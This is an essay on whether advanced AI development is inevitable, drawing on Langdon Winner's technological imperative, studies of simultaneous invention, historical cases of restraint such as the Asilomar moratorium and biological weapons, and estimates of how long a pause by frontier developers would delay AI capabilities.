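Winner derives the imperative from his definition of technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He adds that there is nothing mysterious about this, since one is only specifying what has to happen before a technology will work.

Some of the requirements are instrumental, meaning the other devices, techniques and organisations a machine needs to be useful. Others are economic, meaning the energy, materials, labour and information that somebody has to provide. A new technology can create a shortage of something nobody had thought of as a resource. For example, there was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them.

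Each requirement has requirements of its own. A car needs fuel, repair shops and highways, and a supply of fuel needs wells and refineries. Winner describes this as providing the means and then "the entire set of means to the means". He borrows another example from the historian David Landes. Textile machines in the industrial revolution increased the demand for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron needed more coal. Moving all of this needed railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal.

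The imperative has a conditional form:

If you want X, and you have chosen M as the means to X, you must supply whatever M needs in order to work.

Philosophers since Kant have called a rule like this a hypothetical imperative. People can comply with it by supplying what the technology requires, finding another means to their goal, or giving up the goal. Winner concentrates on cases where people have already chosen the technology and carry on until the whole system works. The rule doesn't require them to make that choice or stick to it.

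Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models form a chain of this kind. Its safety research requires such models, building them requires chips and staff, paying for those requires revenue, and earning revenue requires products that customers prefer to competitors'. Each step may be sound. But someone who doubts that safety research requires a frontier model of one's own can accept all the later steps and still think the company should not be building frontier models.

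People sometimes meet a technology's requirements before it exists. Winner's examples are countries that set out to modernise by studying the industrial nations and recreating their conditions, from new institutions to weaker family ties. Here, he says, the effects in a sense come before their cause. AI developers do something similar when they commit money to chips and power for models they have not yet trained.

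### "Can implies ought"

In popular use, "technological imperative" often means instead that people will build whatever they can build. A likely source is Hasan Ozbekhan's paper *The triumph of technology: "can" implies "ought"* (1967), which the System Development Corporation published. The subtitle reverses the ethical principle "ought implies can", by which nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

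The abstract of *The Triumph of Technology* calls the title "almost a riddle" and places the discussion within normative planning, which includes the choice of goals. It describes a situation "in which we view technology as triumphant", which is a way of thinking about technology rather than a law that people must obey. Ozbekhan may not have been the first to use the formula, and the idea is certainly older. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that once he saw how to make the hydrogen bomb, it was clear to him "that one had to at least make the thing".

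"Can implies ought" and "can implies will" are also different claims. "Can implies will" is a prediction, and a single technology that people could have built but never did would refute it as a universal rule. "Can implies ought" is a norm, which people may hold and sometimes break. Winner's imperative is neither of these claims, because it applies only to people who have already chosen a technology.

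At the end of his book, Winner discusses something close to Ozbekhan's formula, though he doesn't call it the imperative. He says people have come to assume that if a device has some narrow use, they ought to adopt it at once, whatever its wider effects. He regards this as a habit that served people fairly well from about the early seventeenth century to the early twentieth but has since become dangerous. He wants them to recover the ability to say "no" as well as "yes", which would be pointless advice if he thought every feasible technology was inevitable.

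People can easily mistake one sense for the other. Suppose hospitals came to depend on an AI system for reading scans. They would need electricity, maintenance and trained staff to keep it running, and switching it off without a replacement could harm patients. All of that would be an imperative in Winner's sense, but it wouldn't show that hospitals had to adopt the system, still less that anyone had to build a more powerful one. Once people can't imagine doing without something, though, they may also find it hard to imagine that their predecessors could have declined it.

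### Why refusal looks mad

Winner calls the imperative a moral standard as well as a practical one. Some technologies supply the necessities of life, so people who neglect their upkeep cause others discomfort or even death. Once a society depends on electricity, its members will judge a plan to supply less of it as they would a plan to supply less food. They will suspect anyone who proposes such a plan of "malice, stupidity, or madness".

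This reaction is reasonable up to a point, since someone who cut off a hospital's power would be malicious or mad. But the same judgement tends to spread to people who only oppose expanding the supply. Winner, describing the logic as its followers see it, writes that a society that relies on electricity must build as many power plants as it needs. However, the amount of electricity people need depends on its price, how efficient their appliances are and what they are used to. Someone who opposes the next power plant may have no objection to the existing ones.

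Winner thinks a common picture of progress makes this harder to see. People imagine that technology can only go forward or backward, and that forward means larger and more complex. This leaves no room to propose a different direction, so people soon accuse anyone who objects to the present one of wanting to return to the Stone Age. Even cautious critics feel obliged to profess their loyalty to technology first. He quotes a National Academy of Sciences report on assessing the effects of technology, which repeatedly denies any wish to restrain it, and he compares such statements to a ritual oath.

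Claiming that a technology is inevitable can be a way to dismiss people who disagree. Winner quotes an enthusiast for supersonic airliners who considered it "obvious to anyone with any sense of history" that such aircraft would come, followed by still faster ones. This implies that anyone who disagreed had no sense of history. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003.

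The standard also affects politicians. Winner argues that those who attend to the requirements of existing systems are practising what everyone regards as realism. They don't need technical training to do this, because any legislator can see what will happen to jobs or the fuel supply. He therefore doesn't blame a hidden elite of engineers.

### Voluntary determinism

When people know in advance what a technology will require, they at least choose those requirements along with it. Winner is more concerned with the requirements people discover after adopting a technology, and with why they so seldom look for them beforehand.

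One of his cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied how the snowmobile changed life among the Skolts, a reindeer-herding people of the Arctic. The herders freely and knowingly took up snowmobiles to make their work faster, but no one chose the social changes that followed. Some herders lost their place in herding and had to work for wages or live with being "unemployed", a role their culture had not had before. Others did well and began to want telephones, washing machines and chain saws. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal. Pelto found that neither technology nor culture alone explained the result, since individual differences between herders also mattered.

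Winner calls such unintended consequences "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom includes anything to prevent them. People have learned that a new technology usually does more than its makers had in mind, and they count on it. They hope for the good surprises and accept the bad ones in return. Insisting on knowing what the computer would do to society before allowing anyone to develop it would have gone against the way modern societies normally proceed.

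Winner calls this pattern "a voluntary determinism". Events look determined because people have agreed not to steer them. He says this arrangement suits them as long as they don't demand to know the outcome too early. Elsewhere he calls the condition "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", since a sleepwalker moves without direction but could wake up.

This account fits frontier AI only in part. Developers have published many warnings about where their technology might lead, so they aren't sleepwalking in the sense of never having asked. But Winner's term would still apply to people who ask and then don't let the answer affect whether they continue.

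### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses "reverse adaptation" for cases in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have, rather than starting with a goal and then looking for a tool, as is usually assumed. Mars Hill Audio connects the term with Ellul and with the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote that technique turns means into ends.

Winner describes how this can happen in very large organisations. Their managers may control the markets they sell in or the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. They may look for a new mission when the old one is complete, as NASA did after the moon landings. They may use advertising to create a need for what they already know how to make. When growth slows, they may find or create a crisis that only further growth can solve.

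Such a crisis is usually a shortage or a threat. In a shortage, an organisation announces that something vital is running out. The shortage may be real, but often only the organisation has the figures. Outsiders can then confirm that supplies are low, but they cannot ask what caused this or what else might be done. Winner's best example is power companies that spent millions advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

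To invoke a threat, officials point to an enemy who is well armed and busy. Winner says that the US Department of Defense kept several such stories ready, so that whenever interest in new weapons flagged, fresh intelligence would reveal a "gap". The method works best in what he calls "the perfect circle", where two defence establishments on different continents can each justify their growth by what the other is doing.

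The circle doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose officials in one country report that a rival is building bombers, and get money to build their own. The rival's officials see the new aircraft and ask for more money too. The first country's next report is then accurate, and better supported than the last one. A sceptic who checks will find real bombers, but counting them won't show how many the rival would have built if the first country had built none.

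Winner accepts that people sometimes choose the goal first and then the means, even in large systems. His hypothesis is that the reverse becomes more important as large systems take over more of social life. He mentions a possible test, working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits each pattern, but says that carrying it out isn't his purpose. His examples, mostly from American politics in the 1960s and 1970s, show that reverse adaptation happens but not how often.

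### More than a truism?

The imperative's central conditional is hard to dispute because it has so little content. For example, anyone who has decided to make an omelette will need eggs. Winner concedes most of this. He writes that the same logic accompanies any significant life choice, since a decision commits a person to further acts that sustain it. His example is parenthood, which he thinks technology closely resembles, although the conditions a technology imposes are "even more routinized and extensive".

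Winner thinks part of what technology adds is scale. The links between systems extend well beyond what anyone anticipated, so "even the most clear-sighted choices may be blind ones". These links also carry a strong social obligation, and a whole society may have to make enormous investments it never chose and might have preferred to avoid.

Unforeseen requirements don't really set technology apart, since having children brings them too. The social obligation is a better candidate. Parents mostly bear the burdens of their own decision, while the person who decides to introduce a technology may bear very few. Early motorists didn't agree to pay for a national road system when they bought their cars, and people who never bought one helped pay for it too. The conditional uses "you" throughout, as if the same person wanted X, chose M and had to supply M's conditions. With a large technology these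 are often different people, and those who had no say in the choice are told that its consequences are necessities.

Winner also makes a bolder claim, which isn't a truism because it could be false. He says that whoever is in charge will have to take roughly the same steps to maintain and extend the technology, whatever they believe in. Marxists would reply that these supposed necessities are really the interests of the ruling class. Winner answers by citing Lenin. In 1918, soon after the revolution, Lenin wrote that Taylorism, the American system of timing and simplifying workers' movements, combined brutal exploitation with great scientific achievements, and that the Soviet Republic must adopt what was valuable in it. Two years later he told a youth congress that communism could not be built without electrifying the whole country.

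This is suggestive, since Lenin had strong ideological reasons to do things differently. But his government also feared its enemies at home and abroad, so he may have copied capitalist methods to keep up with capitalist states. The example fits either explanation, but if the pressure came from rivalry, the requirements of the machinery explain less than Winner supposes.

It can also be hard to tell which requirements are genuine. Engineers can show that a power station needs fuel, but it is much harder to show that a city needs the power station, and the people best placed to say so often work for the company that runs it. Winner proposes a way to find out, which he calls "epistemological Luddism" after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though he does not want to smash anything. He suggests that people agree to do without a car, a telephone or some part of an institution's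 machinery for a time, note what they missed, and then decide whether they want it back. He also suggests leaving some failing systems unrepaired to see what people come up with instead. The idea is still associated with him. When the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him a share of its Bernal Prize in 2020, Alfred Nordmann devoted a response to the idea's roots in twentieth-century modernism.

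The method can be used only on technologies that people can safely do without for a while. They can give up the telephone for a month and then take it back, but a city can't go a month without water. Such an experiment is least disruptive before anyone depends on the technology.

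## Whether what can be built always gets built

If people always build what they can, it follows that they will build advanced AI once they can. The founders of Mechanize rely on a general rule of this kind. The best evidence for the rule is how often several people have invented the same thing at about the same time.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1917 the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber argued that inventions arrive in an order that no individual controls. Five years later the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010). Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, for example, and at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested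 that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

Their list shows that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate, most of which find that it is low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy estimates from this that a project had about a 2.5% chance of being overtaken before it was finished. In structural biology, where scientists register nearly every protein structure in a shared database, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

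Clancy then estimates how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If p is the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in any one year, and p stays constant, then

chance that nobody has made it after n years = (1 − p)^n.

If an idea has a 2% to 3% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that nobody has discovered it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it remains undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that ideas have plenty of backup discoverers if people can see in advance that they will matter, and few otherwise.

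A count of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, fits this. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 of these more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley says that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors. That looks too high, since the count found no parallel effort for 85 of its 190 inventions. Still, people expect AI to matter, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

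The chance that a technology gets built depends on how many people are trying to build it. Suppose ten teams work independently on the same machine, and each has a 5% chance of completing it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds within five years is about 92%. With one team it is about 23%, and with none it is zero, even if everybody knows how to begin.

One of Kroeber's own examples shows this. He noted that two expeditions reached the South Pole in a single summer, although nobody had been there before. Their leaders, Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, were each trying to get there first. After Scott's party left in January 1912, nobody stood at the Pole again until an American aircraft landed there in 1956. Getting there had hardly become more difficult, but people had less reason to go.

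Robert Merton, whom the founders of Mechanize cite in their support, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. So while many people are working on a technology, simultaneous invention is good evidence of roughly when it will arrive. But if they all agreed to stop, Merton's condition about investigators would not be met.

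The lists also leave out everything that nobody made. Ogburn and Thomas could record the telegraph, but not a machine that five people could each have built in 1850 but didn't. The 190 inventions come from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions, which has the same gap. To test whether people always build what they can, a historian would have to start with a list of feasible technologies and count how many of them were built. That would be very hard, because it is often unclear whether an unbuilt machine would have worked.

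### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the rule, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

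The condition is about research as a whole, so it would still hold if governments banned one technology and science continued elsewhere. Bostrom expects people to obtain neglected capabilities anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress eventually makes the direct route easy enough to take only a tiny effort. This is a serious problem for any long-term effort to restrain AI. If chips and training methods keep improving, thousands of people might be able to break a ban in 20 years that only a few large companies could break today.

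Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that people never develop it. Or people might be able to develop one but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would therefore be circular, because the conjecture is true only if no such ban ever succeeds.

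The conjecture also has no deadline. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that people may obtain a capability without using it. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time, or not at all. So the conjecture supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually, but is compatible with a delay of 50 years or more.

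### Surveys of technologies people did without

Some researchers have looked for technologies that lists of inventions leave out. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it, or abandoned it after developing it, though he says many need much more analysis. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought their development was inevitable.

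AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, chooses its cases more strictly. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The group's list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate), with an estimated value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

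Maas and AI Impacts both set out to find restraint, so their collections can't show how common it is, any more than Ogburn and Thomas could show how common simultaneous invention is. But one sound case is enough to refute the claim that what can be built always gets built, so the details of each case matter more than the number of cases. It is hard to tell restraint from ordinary failure. For instance, some people blame cultural prejudice for electric cars losing out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, but the batteries of the time were also much worse than petrol for long journeys.

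### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria could copy genes spliced together this way. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment that might have carried genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists had warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

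In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no violation came to light. In February 1975 some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Scientists would do the riskier experiments in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and continue to postpone the most dangerous ones.

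In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them a few years later, as scientists came to think they had overestimated the danger. Winner remarks that the moratorium didn't last, but its organisers meant it to be temporary.

The moratorium probably held because it was short, covered only some experiments, and came from some of the people best placed to do them. Few laboratories had the skills, and most depended on public funders who could cut them off. Large commercial rewards were also some way off. Boyer didn't co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976, and insulin from modified bacteria didn't go on sale until 1982. The case shows that a whole field can stop on purpose and start again under rules, but not that it could have stopped for decades.

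### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass on the change. CRISPR, which researchers turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012, made this much cheaper and easier. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create a child this way until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already had laws against it.

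The restraint failed within three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He needed only a small team, some willing couples and the help of fertility specialists. He worked largely in secret, although several foreign scientists knew something of his plans and gave no public warning. A third edited child was born in 2019.

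Other scientists condemned He Jiankui within days, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he didn't go ahead. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the birth of another gene-edited baby, though some American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

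He Jiankui's experiment supports the claim if "inevitable" means only that somebody will do a thing once. It is evidence against the claim if the word means that a technology will come into general use, because the punishment and public disapproval seem to have discouraged others. There was also fairly little to gain, since most couples who fear passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

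A single violation could matter much more for AI. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment produced three children and gave other people very little they could use, whereas somebody who secretly trained a dangerous AI model could copy it without limit.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969 but kept research on defences. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value, because germs take days to make people ill and the wind can blow them the wrong way. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and it did not want to draw poorer countries' attention to a cheap means of mass killing.

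The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

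The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the best historical evidence for doubting an AI treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it on an enormous scale for almost 20 years. The buildings were visible, but their purpose was easy to disguise because the same equipment can make vaccines. Mistrust also helped to keep the programme going. The American programme had closed, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed this and thought they were still in a race.

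However, the United States didn't rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned that the Soviets had violated the treaty. Nixon had given the weapons up before the treaty existed, for reasons that didn't depend on what the Soviets did. Restraint of this kind is more durable than a bargain, but a country has to believe that it loses little by holding back.

### The German bomb

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were afraid that Germany would get one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. Their fear was reasonable, since nuclear fission was a German discovery and the German army started a uranium programme that same year.

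By early 1942, however, the German army had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the work to a civilian research council. That June, Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and gave him little hope of a bomb soon. Speer provided modest funds for research on a reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, the Allied effort to build the bomb, was just getting under way and would employ more than 100,000 people at its peak.

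The judgement about cost and time is enough to explain Germany's decision, and conscience had little to do with it. Some of its scientists later hinted that they had held back on moral grounds, but most historians doubt this. Germany still chose not to pursue a weapon that turned out to be feasible, even though its government would have had few scruples about using one.

The Allies didn't know that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Allied bomb project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of the year after learning that the Germans had given up. No other scientist there is known to have left for that reason. Rotblat later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work,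 some because they hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

"If we don't, they will" was a reasonable belief about a German atomic bomb in 1939, but it was false from about 1942. Secrecy kept the Allies from finding out for more than two years, and by then their own bomb project had other purposes. Somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the mistaken belief may well have brought it forward, because without the fear of Germany the United States might not have spent so much on an unproven weapon in the middle of a war. The belief may also have hastened the Soviet bomb, since the first one, tested in 1949, closely followed a design that spies had taken from Los Alamos.

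### How far AI resembles these cases

Restraint seems to hold best when few people can do the work, others can see what they are doing, the immediate reward is small, and the profession disapproves. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the conditions overlap. But these conditions help explain why biologists in 1974 could stop together while the 1972 convention failed to stop the Soviet Union.

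Frontier AI costs far more than gene editing, so it better meets the condition that few actors can do it. Borretti argues that it would once have been much easier to call nuclear proliferation inevitable than it is to call advanced AI inevitable now, since countries as different as Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted the bomb. But if training becomes cheaper, more actors could build frontier AI, as Bostrom's argument suggests.

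AI only partly meets the condition of visibility. A company can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as it is hard to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because researchers can develop them without a new building.

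Professional norms in AI are weak. Berg and his colleagues could count on public funders' support, and a doctor who implants an edited embryo risks losing the right to practise. But nobody needs a licence to train a large model, and AI companies can pay for their own research. Some of their staff share Rotblat's worries, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company can stop some work for a time, but the profession as a whole does not regard building more capable AI as misconduct.

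AI clearly doesn't meet the condition that the immediate reward be small. It promises a general economic and military advantage, which none of the restrained technologies in these cases did. Recombinant DNA had commercial promise but gave no country power over others, and biological weapons offered armies little that they didn't already have. The atomic bomb did promise a decisive advantage, and the Americans kept building it even after the German threat had gone. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one participant argues that AI's benefits are also much easier to realise than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. That would make it harder for policymakers to win support for strict rules.

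This is a good reason to expect AI to be harder to restrain than any of these technologies, but countries sometimes hold back from a technology even when its benefits are large. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth trillions of dollars a year, yet no country has attempted it on a large scale. One explanation is that the benefits would be spread across the world, whereas an AI company can charge for its product. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear weapons programs despite the bomb's military value, though only after other countries had built it. Their example suggests that agreements can limit how far a powerful technology spreads, which is easier than preventing its invention.

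The reward also depends on what people expect AI to do. Borretti denies that superintelligence would be a prize, because he expects humans to lose control of it and gain nothing from the growth it brings. If governments agreed with him, they would have a reason to hold back similar to Nixon's in 1969, when he decided that biological weapons weren't worth having. Many developers and investors currently expect the opposite.

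People have also usually given up only part of a technology. Berg and his colleagues postponed a few kinds of experiment and carried on with the rest. Nixon kept research on defences against germs, and countries that ban heritable editing often allow doctors to edit the genes of existing patients. A ban on superintelligence that left ordinary AI products alone would follow the same pattern, and would cost companies much less than a ban on all advanced AI. But a biologist can describe a forbidden experiment before anyone does it, whereas developers often don't know what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it.

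## Whether another developer would fill the gap

A developer who is thinking of holding back needs to know how much later advanced AI would arrive as a result. The delay is the date on which a capability arrives without that developer, minus the date on which it arrives with it. If T(S) is again the arrival date when the actors in S abstain, then

delay(S) = T(S) − T(nobody).

Researchers can observe only one of these dates, so they can't measure the delay directly. They can instead measure lags, the time one developer takes to match what another has already done. A lag is a first estimate of how soon the follower would have reached the same point alone.

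### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 until OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98 days, so other companies needed more than six months to retake the lead. But a company can also catch up without taking the lead. Forty-seven days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it. In mid-April 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within three points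 of one another in Epoch AI's data, a gap well inside the margin of error.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, counting an open model as caught up once it was no longer clearly worse. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag was six months.

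The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a whole company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that these results don't cover other abilities or show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

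Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. Some of CAISI's tests were unpublished, so developers couldn't prepare for them. Similarly, Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, but in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did well on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took those results, ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink.

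But British and American testers found the model well behind at cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the best models managed it in about 20. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but it measured the ability Amodei had been talking about.

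Some people measure the gap in points rather than months, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Epoch measures a gap of 8 points between open and closed models, about 5% of the leading score. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap in months is the relevant one for estimating delay, and four to eight months seems a fair range for Chinese developers.

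### Three illustrative cases

Suppose the leading developers would reach some capability in 12 months, and that if they stopped, the remaining developers would continue at their current speed. Stopping would then delay the capability by as long as the closest remaining developer is behind the leaders. The results below are illustrations, not forecasts.

If one leading developer stops, the average delay is about seven weeks, or zero if that developer was not going to be first. But the delay might be much longer if the developer stopped just before an advance that would have put it well ahead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles. One company makes an advance and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year is the clearest example, and a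 company founded by former OpenAI employees ended it.

If all the leading American developers stop, the closest remaining ones are Chinese, and the delay is four to eight months.

If every developer with large computing clusters stops, including the Chinese ones, there is no measured lag to use. The remaining developers have to wait until training becomes cheap enough for the clusters they have. Let K be how many times more computing power the capability needs than they can muster, on the day it would otherwise have arrived. Let g be the factor by which that need shrinks each year as methods improve. If their clusters stay the same size, then

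delay in years = log K / log g.

Epoch's data suggest that g, the factor by which the necessary computing power falls each year, is roughly three. DeepSeek-V3 came out about 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, developers with a tenth of the necessary computing power would have to wait about two years, and developers with a hundredth would have to wait about four. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the delay would be shorter if the remaining developers could buy more chips.

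### Followers need someone to follow

All these lags come from years when the leaders kept developing AI and followers learned from them throughout. If the leaders stopped, followers might take much longer to make the same advances than these lags suggest.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies with far less computing power stay close to the leading developers. They can hire people who know the leaders' methods, or work out those methods from published hints. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers can also train on the outputs of a better model. Epoch's rough guess is that this lets them reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

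Followers also benefit from knowing that something works. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They might have taken much longer to commit money and chips to the idea if nobody had shown that it worked. Investors are presumably also more willing to fund a follower when a leader has already found customers.

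ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares China's position to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. The second figure is compatible with one the blogger Scott Alexander bases on computing power alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he equates America's tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Chinese developers are closer than that, and drafting is a likely reason.

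In the autumn of 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that China's lag behind American models could grow from three to six months to nine months. This is what one would expect if Chinese developers depend on American chips and models. But American models also improved sharply at about the same time, and one of the main rankings changed its method, so it is hard to say how much the new restrictions widened the gap.

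A simple formula shows how much drafting could matter. Suppose the leaders would reach a capability in m months, the followers are L months behind, and the followers work at a fraction r of the leaders' former pace once the leaders stop. Then

delay = (m + L)/r − m.

If r is 1, the delay equals the lag. If r is smaller, the delay also depends on m, because the followers have to cover the whole remaining distance at the slower pace. With a lag of seven months and a capability 12 months away, the delay is about 13 months at three-quarters pace and 26 months at half pace.

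| Who stops | Delay if the others keep their pace | Delay if the others slow down |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer | About 7 weeks | About 3 months (at 90% of the former pace) |
| All leading American developers | 4 to 8 months | 9 to 15 months (at 75%), or 20 to 28 months (at 50%) |
| Every developer with large clusters | 2 to 4 years | 6 to 11 years (if the computing power needed falls 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold) |

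Nobody has measured how much the other companies would slow down, so the right-hand column shows only how sensitive the answer is to that slowdown. If only one company stopped, the slowdown would probably be small, because the remaining leaders do their own research and could still copy one another. They might even speed up. If they hired the engineers of the company that stopped, rented its chips and worked 10% faster as a result, the delay would shrink from seven weeks to about 11 days.

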